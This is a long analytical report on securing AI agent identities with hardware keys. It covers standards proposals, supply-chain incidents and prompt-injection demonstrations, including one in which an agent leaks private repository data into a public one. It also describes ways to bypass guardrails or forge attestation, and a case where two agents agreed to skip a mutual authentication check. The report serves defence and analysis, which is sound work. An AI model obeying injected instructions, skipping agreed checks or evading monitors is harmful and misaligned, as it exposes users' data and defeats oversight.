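The agencies recommend giving every agent its own keys or certificates, authenticating both ends of each connection, and keeping a registry of approved agents. They say systems should refuse any agent or key not in the registry. They warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, share between agents or protect poorly, but they do not specify a type of key storage in their list of identity measures. They also recommend isolating agents in "enclaves", by which they mean separate parts of a network, not TEEs.

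One of the agencies' scenarios shows why they give more attention to permissions. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then modifies contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted identity. As with the forged quote, the attacker never needs the agent's key. The agencies' remedies include narrower permissions, checks on every request and human approval for high-stakes actions.

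NIST is at an earlier stage. According to Ganesan, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has begun a project on identity for software and AI agents, and has published a concept paper and a summary of the comments it received. The center's projects usually end in a voluntary guide that shows how to build a system from available products. Such a guide could influence what companies buy but would not require them to buy anything.

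### The legal status of the proposals

None of the six schemes is binding, even where its author writes "must".

| Scheme | What it grades | How strongly it asks for a hardware key | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Capability and risk | Recommended for the top class | Industry guidance, approved by the Coalition's steering committee |
| Sharif | Authority | Preferred at every level | Individual Internet-Draft; the July version expires on 26 January 2027 |
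| Drake | Hardware behind the identity | Optional, but relying parties may insist | Individual Internet-Draft; the May version expired on 24 November 2026 |
| Zou and colleagues | Protection of the key | Operator's choice | Research paper; tests and proofs to follow |
| Ganesan | Protection of the key and runtime | Relying party's choice | Research design, not yet fully built |
| Algithami | Controls on signing | Needed for level 3, unless signing is multi-party | Appendix to a survey |

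Individual Internet-Drafts, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) does not endorse, last at most six months unless a new version is posted. Drake's May version has expired, so the proposal has lapsed unless a newer version has replaced it. Sharif's July version is still current but visibly unfinished. It gives two different identifying numbers for the certificate field that contains the trust level, and software that used one number couldn't read certificates that used the other.

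An IETF working group has its own draft on agent identity, called AIMS. It carries more weight than individual drafts, although it is not a standard yet either. AIMS treats agents like other automated software and combines existing methods for identifying programs and granting them access. According to Ganesan, it does not tie an agent's keys to a device. Its hardware requirements are therefore weaker than those in several of the individual proposals.

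No law or widely used contract standard appears to require a key to be kept in certified hardware just because an AI agent uses it. The closest in subject is the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to have cybersecurity appropriate to their risks. But it doesn't prescribe a type of key storage, and an agent that orders bearings would not normally count as high-risk. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act classes hardware with tamper-resistant enclosures as critical products, for which the Commission may require certification. A certification requirement would apply to companies that sell HSMs, but it wouldn't require anyone to use one.

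Some general rules do apply to agents because of the work they do. Code signing and qualified EU seals require certified devices whether an employee or an agent starts the process. US agencies must use FIPS-validated cryptography to protect sensitive data, but that can be software. The payment card industry's data security standard, which merchants accept by contract, does not require hardware to store the keys that protect saved card numbers. Companies can put the keys in a secure device, encrypt them with other keys or split them into parts, and these options are the same whether a person or an agent uses the keys.

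Requirements could also come without new legislation. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, tells companies to expect "increasing compliance expectations" and to keep records of how they reduce risk. A large customer could go further and require hardware-backed keys in its contracts. The customer would then have to define which agents the clause covers, what level of protection it requires and what evidence the customer will accept.

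## Stolen keys and misused keys

Secure hardware prevents attackers from copying an agent's private keys, short of an attack on the device itself. The main argument for requiring hardware keys is that this would stop attackers from stealing them. But in most of the documented incidents, the attackers took bearer tokens rather than private keys, and in some they used access to do damage without needing to copy any credentials.

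### What attackers took

Ganesan argues for hardware by citing incidents involving the code-hosting site GitHub, the software project Nx, and npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Sambrook and Sovio cite OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. The table also lists two related cases from 2026, at the software project TanStack and at OpenAI.

The last column assumes that each service would have accepted a signature instead of a token. This assumption favors the argument for hardware, because an operator can't use an HSM to log in to a service that only accepts tokens.

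| Case | What the attacker used | Kind of credential | What a non-exportable key would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub demonstration, May 2025 | The agent's own access | None stolen | Nothing |
| Nx release job, August 2025 | npm publishing token | Bearer secret | No publishing from the attacker's machine, but the hijacked job could still publish |
| Computers that installed Nx, August 2025 | Mostly GitHub, npm and cloud credentials | Mostly bearer secrets | No later reuse from elsewhere |
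| Shai-Hulud worm, September 2025 and August 2026 | npm, GitHub and cloud credentials | Bearer secrets | The worm could publish only from infected machines |
| OpenClaw user, February 2026 | Gateway token and device key | One bearer secret, one private key | No copy of the key, but the token would still work |
| TanStack release job, May 2026 | Short-lived token identifying the job | Bearer secret | Nothing, if the job could call the key |
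| OpenAI, May 2026 | Code-signing keys in source code repositories | Private keys | No exposure |

OpenAI's case best supports storing keys in hardware. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), malware on two employees' computers reached internal repositories that contained signing keys for its Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the keys, but it replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. If the keys had been in HSMs with export disabled, the repositories would have contained no signing keys to copy. These keys belonged to a company rather than an agent, but HSMs would protect the keys of an agent that signs software releases in the same way.

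In the OpenClaw theft, credential-stealing malware copied one user's configuration files, according to Infostealers, a site that covers such malware. One file contained a gateway token, which lets its holder connect to the user's agent if the agent is reachable from the internet. Another contained the private key that the user's device signs with. A TPM would have protected the private key but not the token.

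Sambrook and Sovio write that the OpenClaw agent lost private keys to an email injection in under five minutes, but the report they cite, by The Hacker News (2026), describes the malware infection. The distinction matters because malware on a computer can read the files directly, without manipulating a model.

A separate OpenClaw flaw exposed tokens without any malware. SonicWall explains that clicking a malicious link would make OpenClaw connect to the attacker's server and send its authentication token, which the attacker could then present to the victim's real gateway. Replacing the token with a signature would not by itself prevent this kind of attack, because the attacker could fetch a challenge from the real gateway, have the victim's device sign it, and forward the result. The signature also has to identify the server it is meant for, so that no other server accepts it.

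### Stealing a credential and using it in place

The Nx attack involved both kinds of harm. Nx is a software build tool installed about six million times a week. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, traces the break-in to an automated check on the titles of proposed code changes. An attacker wrote a title containing shell commands, and the check ran them. That access let the attacker make the project's release job run a malicious script, which copied the job's npm token. The attacker then used the token to publish infected versions of Nx for four hours.

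Nx noticed that the infected versions lacked provenance, a signed record of the repository and build that produced a package. npm let people install them anyway. A hardware key would have kept the attacker from publishing from elsewhere, but the malicious script was running inside the release job and could have requested signatures from an HSM if the job could.

The infected packages then searched developers' computers for credentials and posted them in public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories, most commonly credentials for GitHub, npm, AWS and OpenAI. The malware also looked for SSH private keys, which developers use to log in to servers. It posted what it found using GitHub's command-line tool on the victim's own machine, where the victim had already logged in, so protecting that login with a hardware key would not have prevented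 the posting.

Two days later, the attackers used the copied GitHub tokens from their own machines, through the anonymising network Tor, to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* counts at least 480 affected accounts and over 6,700 repositories, while GitGuardian counts 10,767 repositories. Non-exportable keys would have prevented this second wave and made the clean-up easier. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories that exposed them.

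AI agents had a minor part in the Nx attack, although it is often described as an attack on them. Ordinary code collected most of the tokens. The malware also started the victims' own AI tools with their permission prompts turned off and told them to list interesting files. GitGuardian found the resulting list on only 95 of the 366 computers where the malware tried this, and some tools refused. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files that the attackers obtained this way.

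The Shai-Hulud worm automated the theft of tokens. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) says the worm infected over 500 packages. It searched each machine for GitHub tokens and cloud API keys, logged in to npm as the developer, and added itself to that developer's other packages. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) describes a new version that spread in August 2026 from the maintainer of keyv, a package with over 600 million downloads a month. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400+ npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, the new version also took tokens for HashiCorp Vault, a product companies use to keep secrets out of files.

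If all these developers had used hardware keys, the worm could still have published from each machine while running there. But cleaning the machines would have ended the attack, because no copied credentials would have remained.

After its break-in, Nx stopped storing an npm token. Its release job now receives a short-lived token that identifies the job, and a person must approve each release. Short-lived tokens limit the damage from a leak, but they don't help when an attacker can run code in the job. On 11 May 2026, attackers took such a token from the memory of TanStack's release job. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes.

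According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for software builds, the attackers proposed a code change that ran automatically in TanStack's repository and left malicious files in a cache. When the release job later loaded the cache, the attackers' code read the token from memory. They used the token to obtain valid signatures on the packages' provenance records, which correctly named TanStack's repository and release job. A check for the expected builder would have passed, much as a measurement of the procurement agent's runtime still matches after the agent reads a forged quote.

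Storing the key in an HSM would have made no difference if the release job could still use it, because the attackers' code ran as part of that job. SLSA's remedy is to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing identity where the build steps can't access it. Operators could use an HSM in such a system, but the isolation is what would have stopped the attack.

### An agent that leaks without a theft

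Nobody stole a credential in the GitHub case. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack on repositories that the security researchers had set up for the purpose. They connected the newly released Claude 4 Opus to a GitHub account through GitHub's official tool server. The account had several private repositories and a public one with a Pacman game. In the public repository, the researchers posted an issue (a bug report that anyone can file) that had a hidden purpose and asked for more information about the author.

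The user asked the agent only to look at the open issues. The agent read the malicious issue, looked through the private repositories, and published what it found in the public repository, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America. GitHub received valid requests from an agent that had permission to read the private repositories and write to the public one. A non-exportable key would have been harder to steal, but GitHub would have received the same requests.

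GitHub (2025) later added a filter that looks for credentials in an agent's tool calls to public repositories. This would help against an agent tricked into posting an API key, but it would not catch a salary. Invariant Labs proposes a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. That rule would have stopped the demonstration, but it would also block legitimate work across repositories.

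The US research organisation MITRE (2026) mapped possible attacks on OpenClaw. It treats stealing stored credentials and making the agent run powerful tools as separate steps. The techniques it observed most often include prompt injection and invoking the agent's tools, and secure key storage doesn't block either.

### Sambrook and Sovio's experiments

Sambrook and Sovio, who work in a Huawei hardware security laboratory in Helsinki, measured how much a key device helps when an agent follows injected instructions. Their paper, published in August 2026, describes a signing system with several layers of checks between the agent and the device. They gave the agent three simple tasks that each involved signing a contract. The material it read contained instructions to do one of four other things, such as signing a different document or revealing a private key.

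The experiment combined three tasks with four attacks to make twelve scenarios. Each scenario was run four times on each of three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), for 144 trials in each condition. The attacks succeeded in 18.1% of baseline trials and in none with all the layers on.

Most of the baseline trials already had the key behind the signing interface, so this result isn't simply the effect of moving keys into hardware. Sambrook and Sovio used two baselines. To test misuse, they kept the device interface and turned off the checks in front of it. To test theft, they gave the agent access to an ordinary folder containing a key file.

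| Attack | Where the key was at baseline | Successes at baseline | Successes with all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different document | Behind the keystore | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Sign an extra document before the task | Behind the keystore | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Reveal the key | In a file | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Total | | 26 of 144 | 0 of 144 |

The attacks that left the key in place succeeded in 18 of 108 trials. These were confused-deputy attacks, in which the keystore signed for the attacker because the request came through a valid session. The checks in front of the keystore reduced these successes to zero. Key storage explains only the drop from 8 successes to 0 in the other 36 trials, where the protected system had no key file for the agent to read.

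Qwen signed the wrong document in 11 of 24 trials but never revealed the key. DeepSeek signed the wrong document in 1 of 24 trials but revealed the key in 6 of 12. An operator choosing between these models would probably not know that the key is more likely to be misused with Qwen and stolen with DeepSeek.

With zero successes in 144 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still reaches 2.6%, or about one in 40. The true rate is probably lower for the attacks tested, since a missing file stays missing and a hash comparison gives the same answer every time. The interval provides no assurance about other attacks. The experiment used one standard wording for its injections, a few short text files, and a system prompt that told the models to follow all instructions.

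Sambrook and Sovio also left out a fourth model, MiniMax-M27, because it followed the injection in only 1 of 48 baseline trials. Including it would lower the baseline from 18.1% to 14.1%. Excluding it is fair, since the checks can't be tested on a model that refuses the attack, but it makes the baseline a poor estimate of the risk for agents in general.

Some agents are harder to trick. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret from an OpenClaw agent by email. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its instructions forbade it to reveal credentials or run commands because of anything in an email. A procurement agent can follow the same rule about credentials, but it can't disregard the contents of its email, because it has to act on the quotes it receives there.

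The main experiment used SoftHSM, the software imitation of an HSM, so it tested the interface and the checks but not physical protection. Sambrook and Sovio also ran their functional tests and timing measurements on a real TPM, but not the attacks. They expect the same security results on the TPM because the checks don't depend on the device.

Speed does depend on where the key is kept. One request took about 10 milliseconds with SoftHSM and 350 with the TPM, and an optional check by an AI judge added about a second to either. When 20 agents shared the TPM, the average request took 31 seconds and 67 of 100 requests failed, almost all because sessions expired while agents waited. A procurement agent that signs a few orders an hour would not have this problem.

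### Checks in front of the key

The strongest of the checks is a commitment made in advance. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the operator hashes the document it is supposed to sign and registers the hash through a channel the agent can't use. When the agent later requests a signature on a document $m'$, the software signs only if

$H(m') = H(m)$

where $m$ is the approved document. The comparison takes less than a millisecond and ignores the agent's reasons for the request. It also worked when the attack came through a tool's description rather than a document. With descriptions that Sambrook and Sovio wrote for the purpose, two of the three models signed the wrong file in 17 of 18 trials without the checks and in none with the hash in place.

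But the operator can only commit to a document that already exists. If a manager at the pump manufacturer approves a 20,000-euro order and leaves the agent to send it, the manager can register the order's hash. The manager can't do this in advance for the order for 400 bearings, because the agent writes it after reading the quote. Sambrook and Sovio suggest committing instead to parts of a transaction, such as its amount and recipient, before the agent reads an invoice. The manufacturer could fix the supplier and delivery address this way and leave the quantity open. The forged quote would then fail, even though its author never touched the runtime or the key.

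Limits on scope and number apply even when no document exists yet. Each session has a list of permitted tools, an expiry time and a maximum number of signatures. Sambrook and Sovio adapted the expiry time and the maximum from *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), in which one agent gives another an encrypted access token that expires after a set time or number of requests. Their tests allowed 15 signatures in five minutes. With those settings, someone who hijacked the procurement agent could place 15 orders of 5,000 euros each, 75,000 euros in total, before the session ended. A limit on total spending would be more useful to the manufacturer than a limit on signatures.

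None of these checks protect the key if the agent can reach it by another route. Ordinary programs such as Git can use an HSM or TPM directly through PKCS #11, the standard interface. An agent that can run shell commands could therefore start Git and get a signature without passing the checks. Sambrook and Sovio recommend using separate keys for agents and for tools that people operate, and keeping the direct connection off machines where agents run.

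The AI judge is a second language model that compares the user's original request with the pending action. The software shows it the file's name, size and part of the hash, but not the contents, which could include hidden instructions. In 60 trials, the judge stopped every attempt to swap in a file with an unrelated name. It stopped none in another 60 trials where the substitute had a plausible name. An attacker will normally choose a plausible name, so the judge can't be the deciding check. It does no better when the user's instruction is open-ended, because it has nothing specific to compare the action with. Sambrook and Sovio keep it only to reject clumsy attacks before they reach a person.

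### Human approval and its limits

A person must approve any request that has no committed hash or that the agent makes after fetching content from the web. If nobody approves in time, the software refuses the request. Sambrook and Sovio tested this rule with an agent told to process an inbox and sign whatever needed signing. Without the rule, the attack succeeded in 87% of trials on one model and in all 30 on another, but it never succeeded with the rule in place.

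However, the experiments had no human approver. Every malicious request waited until it timed out, and in the test of legitimate work, the software approved requests automatically. The experiments therefore confirm that an unanswered request stays unsigned, but they don't measure whether a manager would tell a forged order from a real one.

People who see many requests tend to approve them without looking, a problem known as approval fatigue. If the procurement agent places 40 orders a day and one in a thousand is fraudulent, the manager would see about one bad order every five weeks. To catch it, the manager would have to read the delivery address on every order and know which addresses are right. Claude Desktop, the program in Invariant Labs' demonstration, asks for confirmation before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

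An attacker can also cause approval fatigue on purpose. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype doesn't limit how many approval requests reach the operator, so a hijacked agent could send dozens of harmless requests before a harmful one. They plan to add a limit per session. An operator can also reduce the number of requests by using fixed rules to approve ordinary orders and having people review only exceptions, such as a new address or an unusually high price.

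### The Agent Authenticator's mandates and approvals

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, combines fixed rules and human approval with hardware keys. Its design draws on passkeys, which replace passwords on many websites. Like a security key, a passkey ties each signature to one site's address, and the browser, rather than the user, supplies that address.

In Ganesan's design, each agent has a different key for each service. The runtime takes the destination's address from the live network connection and includes it in the data to be signed. The model can request a connection to a server but cannot set the address in the signed data. An attacker who got OpenClaw to connect to a malicious server, as in the flaw SonicWall describes, would get either no signature or one that the real gateway would reject.

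Before an agent can use a key, a named person must sign a mandate that lists which services the agent may use, what it may do there, which actions need fresh approval and when the permission expires. The person reads the mandate in plain language and signs its hash with an ordinary passkey, on a phone if necessary. A purchasing manager at the pump manufacturer might sign a mandate for orders of up to 5,000 euros from two suppliers over the next 30 days, with fresh approval required for any new delivery address.

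An order would then go through these steps:

1. The agent asks to send an order, and the supplier's system returns a one-time challenge.
2. The authenticator, a program separate from the agent, checks the order against the mandate.
3. If the order needs approval, the authenticator sends a summary of it to the manager's phone. The manager's passkey signs a hash covering that order and that challenge, so nobody can reuse the approval for another order.
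4. The agent's hardware key signs the supplier's address, the challenge, the action, the mandate's hash and a counter that goes up with each use.
5. The supplier checks the signatures and the mandate, then issues a short-lived access token that works only together with the agent's key.

If the supplier sees a counter value that has not increased, it treats the key as cloned and revokes it. The forged quote would reach the manager's phone, which would show the attacker's warehouse as the delivery address, but the manager could still approve the quote by mistake. If the manager's mandate did not list new addresses as an exception, the order would go out without anyone seeing it.

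The authenticator also records every action it signs or refuses, including the agent, the mandate, the target and the outcome. It links the records in a chain of hashes, like the one in a measured launch, and sends the latest hash with each request, so suppliers have copies to check against the log. If someone at the manufacturer later deleted an order from the log, the recalculated chain would no longer match those copies. An administrator can still switch the authenticator off, but this would leave a visible gap in the log. The records would help an investigator find out whether a person approved the fraudulent order, but not which quote caused it, because they don't cover what the agent read.

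Ganesan expects the design to block the Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks and to contain the GitHub attack. These predictions are based on incident reports rather than tests, because nobody has built the full system yet. The prediction for Nx and Shai-Hulud is reasonable where services accept hardware keys and publishing requires approval. Many services accept neither hardware keys nor mandates. For those, the authenticator would fetch an ordinary token and keep it away from the model.

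Whether a mandate would have stopped the GitHub leak depends on what the user signed. A mandate for the Pacman repository alone would have stopped it. But a user who wanted help with several projects might have signed one that also covered the private repositories, and the agent's actions would then have been within its mandate. Ganesan acknowledges that an attacker can still misuse any service the mandate permits.

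The authenticator checks which program started a request. This would exclude an AI tool that the Nx malware launched, but not an agent that the authenticator launched properly and that then read a malicious document. Ganesan also says that user studies are needed to learn whether people would read the approval requests carefully.

### Mistakes with valid access

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. Suppose the plant needs bearings for a 25-millimetre shaft, but the model copies the part number for a 20-millimetre shaft from the next row of the stock list. It orders 400 of them from an approved supplier, for delivery to the plant, at 4,700 euros. The HSM signs the order and the runtime's measurement matches. The order is also within the mandate, so the manager receives no alert on their phone.

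Sambrook and Sovio count invented tool calls among the threats to their system, but their security tests simulated deliberate attacks, not an agent's own mistakes. Their list of permitted tools would block a call to a tool that is not on the list, but it would not catch a wrong part number in a permitted call. To catch that, the manufacturer would need software that compares each order with the plant's stock and machines, or a person who knows which bearings fit.

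A cancellation period agreed with the supplier would also limit the loss. Without one, the manufacturer may have to pay for the bearings, and the hardware-protected signature makes it harder to argue that someone else placed the order.

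## Whether secure hardware can bind the agent's operator

In most of the cases so far, the attacker was an outsider, and secure hardware would have protected the operator. Some proposals use the same hardware to let services and regulators hold the operator to rules. Hardware could help govern agents in four ways, but each also depends on something hardware can't provide.

| Function | What the hardware contributes | What else has to be true |
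|---|---|---|
| Attributing actions | Signatures that only one device can make | Someone has recorded who is responsible for the device |
| Revoking an agent | A key that services can refuse to accept | The agent needs those services to do harm |
| Limiting duplicate identities | A physical object behind each identity | The object costs more than a false identity is worth |
| Proving that safeguards run | A signed measurement of the safeguard's code | The safeguard works, and the operator can't forge the measurement |

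### Tracing an action to an operator

If a private key can't leave its chip, every signature made with the key came from that chip. An investigator looking into a fraudulent order still has to find out who is responsible for the chip.

The registry that Drake proposes would give each agent a permanent number tied to its hardware, so a supplier could recognise an agent that had cheated it before. But the operator's contact address is optional, and Drake leaves open whether an agent needs a human operator. If there is an address, the registrar that enrolled the agent keeps it private, and an investigator would have to request it through legal or dispute channels that a future governing body would define. Registrars must also delete their logs of issued tokens within 24 hours, so evidence of what the agent did would have to come from the services it used.

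The number identifies the machine rather than the software on it, so the pump manufacturer could replace its agent's model and keep both the number and the reputation the old model had earned.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) proposes the Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy, a framework for companies in which every agent has a named human owner before it launches. The paper recommends adding hardware attestation only after a company has registered its agents and assigned owners, because attesting an agent that nobody is responsible for has no governance value.

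### Revoking a key without stopping the agent

Drake says an agent's identity, like a birth certificate, can't be revoked, but a registrar can disable the device behind it. The agent then can't obtain new login tokens. Tokens already issued keep working until they expire, and Drake suggests a lifetime of no more than five minutes. A service that can't wait that long can check with the registrar on each request.

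Drake's grounds for disabling a device or retiring an identity include lost or compromised hardware and a fraudulent enrolment. They don't cover an agent that commits fraud from genuine, properly enrolled hardware. Drake leaves each service to decide for itself whether to block such an agent.

Disabling the key doesn't stop the agent, which can keep running code on its own server and using API keys at services that don't check the registry. Only someone who controls the machine, such as the operator, the cloud provider or a person who can cut the power, can stop the agent. The kill switch in Sharif's proposed certificate works only if the operator's software responds to it.

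Revoking the procurement agent's credential would be almost as good as stopping the program, because the agent can't spend money if suppliers refuse its orders. Revocation would do little against an agent that breaks into other companies' systems with stolen passwords, since that agent never presents its own credential.

### One device, one identity

Drake's main target is the Sybil attack, in which one operator poses as thousands of independent agents, for example to post fake reviews or claim free trials. As a defence, each device is permanently limited to backing one identity within a namespace, a separately run part of the registry, even after that identity is retired. An identity may have several devices as backups, but they don't add to its reputation.

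#### An operator that buys many devices

Under the rule, each identity costs money, but an operator can buy as many as they like. They profit from another device whenever they earn more from the false identity than the device costs. At $30 for a USB security key, 1,000 identities cost $30,000. That would deter a spammer who earns a few cents from each account, but not someone who could make a million dollars by manipulating a market. The operator can also use each identity at every service that accepts the registry, which lowers the cost per service.

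An operator can get more identities more cheaply by enrolling one device in several namespaces, once in each. Anyone who owns an internet domain can run a namespace, and these private namespaces are the only ones for now. A dishonest namespace owner could also issue many identities for one device.

Drake relies mainly on registry operators and the governing body to catch such duplicates by comparing hardware fingerprints, hashes that identify each device. The draft is inconsistent about whether anyone else could do so. One passage says any verifier can compare fingerprints, while another says services don't have access to them.

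#### Virtual TPMs

A company that rents an ordinary virtual machine usually gets a virtual TPM, and whoever runs the hypervisor can create as many of these as they want. A service that accepted virtual TPMs would therefore have little protection against duplicates, but refusing them would shut out many honest agents in the cloud.

A service could compromise by accepting virtual TPMs only from well-known cloud providers. The providers' prices and account checks would then limit duplicates, though a small virtual machine can cost about a cent an hour.

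#### One server with thousands of agents

Suppose a hosting company runs agents for 5,000 customers on one server with one TPM. Under Drake's rule, the TPM can back only one identity. If all the agents share that identity, a service that blocks one of them blocks them all, and an investigator can trace an action only as far as the server. The company could instead plug in thousands of USB security keys, or give each agent a software key in the lowest tier.

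Drake also allows a chip to certify a software key for up to an hour when the chip signs too slowly. This would reduce the load on a TPM that can produce around ten signatures a second, but the software key represents the same identity, so it wouldn't separate one customer's agent from another's.

Kurtz and Krawiecka point to the platform by Bodea and colleagues, which runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine and logs each agent's actions separately. That would solve the attribution problem. But software inside the virtual machine separates the agents, so a service would have to trust that software, and the number of agents would no longer depend on the number of devices.

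Because the rule is permanent, it also affects honest buyers. A company that buys a used server whose TPM already backs an identity can't enrol that TPM under a new identity in the same namespace, so it would need another device or a lower tier.

### Proving that a safeguard ran

Operators often say that their agents check every answer with a safety filter, but users can't see whether the filter ran. An operator could settle the question by publishing the whole agent, but many treat their system prompts as trade secrets. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, by researchers at the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, describes a way to prove that a filter ran while keeping the agent private:

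1. The developer loads an open-source program into a TEE. The program contains the guardrail, which is the filter, and the hardware measures both.
2. The program loads the developer's private agent, which is not part of the measurement.
3. Every message to and from the agent passes through the program.
4. For each response $r$ to an input $x$, the TEE signs a document that contains the measurement and $\text{Hash}(x, r)$.
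5. The user calculates the expected measurement from the public source code, then compares it and the hash with those in the document.

The researchers tested the design with an OpenClaw agent on AWS Nitro Enclaves. They used two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a fact-checking tool. Verification caught every change they made in 10 trials that modified the guardrail's code, 100 that modified the signed document and 100 that modified the response.

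Inside the TEE, the guardrails and the agent took 25–38% longer to run, and signing each document added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a basic server that could run the same agent. That is about $140 a month instead of $8. The server costs more mainly because the enclave has to hold an entire operating system and the guardrail's software in memory, so it needs a larger machine.

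The researchers warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 54% of the unsafe examples, so nearly half could have gone through with a valid proof. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and test harmful text against it in private until some gets through. If the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may bypass the guardrail entirely, so the researchers suggest keeping only text prompts private.

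Each proof also covers only one response. An operator could run a second copy of the agent without the guardrail and use it with anyone who doesn't ask for proof. A rule based on such proofs would work only if services rejected every request that came without one.

Proof that the check on the procurement agent's 5,000-euro limit ran would be more useful to a supplier than proof that Llama Guard ran, because a program can apply a spending limit without error.

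### Verified hardware and unverified behaviour

Kurtz and Krawiecka explain why attestation can't go much further. When a program follows a fixed path, attesting the program also attests its behaviour. An AI agent decides what to do as it works, so its measurement doesn't determine its actions. Verifying the hardware also doesn't establish which tools an agent may use or which data it may see. Kurtz and Krawiecka therefore want agents to carry separate signed statements of their permissions.

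Kurtz and Krawiecka also suggest measuring an agent's tools at startup, so that a service could confirm the agent has those tools and no others. But tools that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read files and send email can leak a company's data. They offer the proposal as a research idea and don't know whether it would work at the scale of a large company.

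Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an experiment in which two agents had a policy of authenticating each other. In one run, the agents agreed that one of them would skip the check. They conclude that ordinary software outside the model must enforce such checks.

### When the operator owns the machine

Suppose an insurer covers the procurement agent's mistakes only if attestation shows that the runtime enforces the 5,000-euro limit. The manufacturer wants to place larger orders without involving a manager but still stay insured. In the earlier example, an intruder who raised the limit lost access to the signing key. Here the manufacturer itself raises the limit, and because it owns the server, it can also open the case.

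*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology, explains that the design does not require trust in whoever runs the hypervisor, but does require trust that whoever hosts the machine will not attack the hardware. In a cloud, the host and the hypervisor's operator are usually the same company. On the manufacturer's own server, the insurer would be relying on the honesty of the company its rule is meant to constrain.

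Since 2025, researchers have shown that physical attacks on TEEs are cheap. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) covers Battering RAM, which the Belgian university KU Leuven announced, and WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises an attack that reached newer servers in October 2025. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) went further in September 2026.

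| Attack | Equipment cost | Access needed | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Brief physical access to the server | Extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers with older DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Up to $1,000 | Physical access | Broke Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Extracted attestation keys from Intel servers with newer DDR5 memory, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
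| DDRop | $159 in parts | One short visit and control of the server's software | Read and changed protected memory on Intel TDX, and forged its measurements; also affects Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |

An operator that owns its server already has all the access listed in the table. Chuang and colleagues say that hobbyists could build their equipment from second-hand parts, although earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The DDRop figure excludes labour and development, but the team has published its designs and code.

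An operator with an extracted attestation key can sign a report for any software. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, so a verifier would have had no warning. They also passed Nvidia's confidential computing check while running GPU workloads without protection.

Chuang and colleagues tried the attack on BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that relies on hardware to constrain its operators. BuilderNet uses Intel TDX so that users don't have to trust the companies that assemble their transactions into blocks. They showed that a dishonest operator could trade ahead of users for profit without detection.

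DDRop fits the insurer's case even more closely. In one demonstration, the researchers started a virtual machine with their own software and replaced its measurement with that of an approved one. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. The manufacturer could use the same attack to run software with a 50,000-euro limit while reporting the approved runtime. TDX's optional stricter memory mode protects other customers' virtual machines from tampering, but it doesn't prevent operators from forging measurements of their own.

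### The chipmakers' replies

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope.

These replies are reasonable if the goal is to protect a customer in a guarded data centre from a hacked hypervisor. They also imply that the products aren't designed to constrain the machine's owner.

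A software update wouldn't solve the problem. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that updates can't change the memory encryption in existing processors. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. Server TEEs omit some of its protections in order to cover far more memory.

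Some attacks don't need physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change the memory of AMD confidential virtual machines or forge valid attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes it alongside a second attack, Skyfall, that exposes data on the same AMD technology, SEV-SNP. AMD designed SEV-SNP to keep out malicious hypervisors, so these attacks, unlike the physical ones, break protections that AMD promises.

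### Moving the machine out of the operator's hands

#### Third-party data centres

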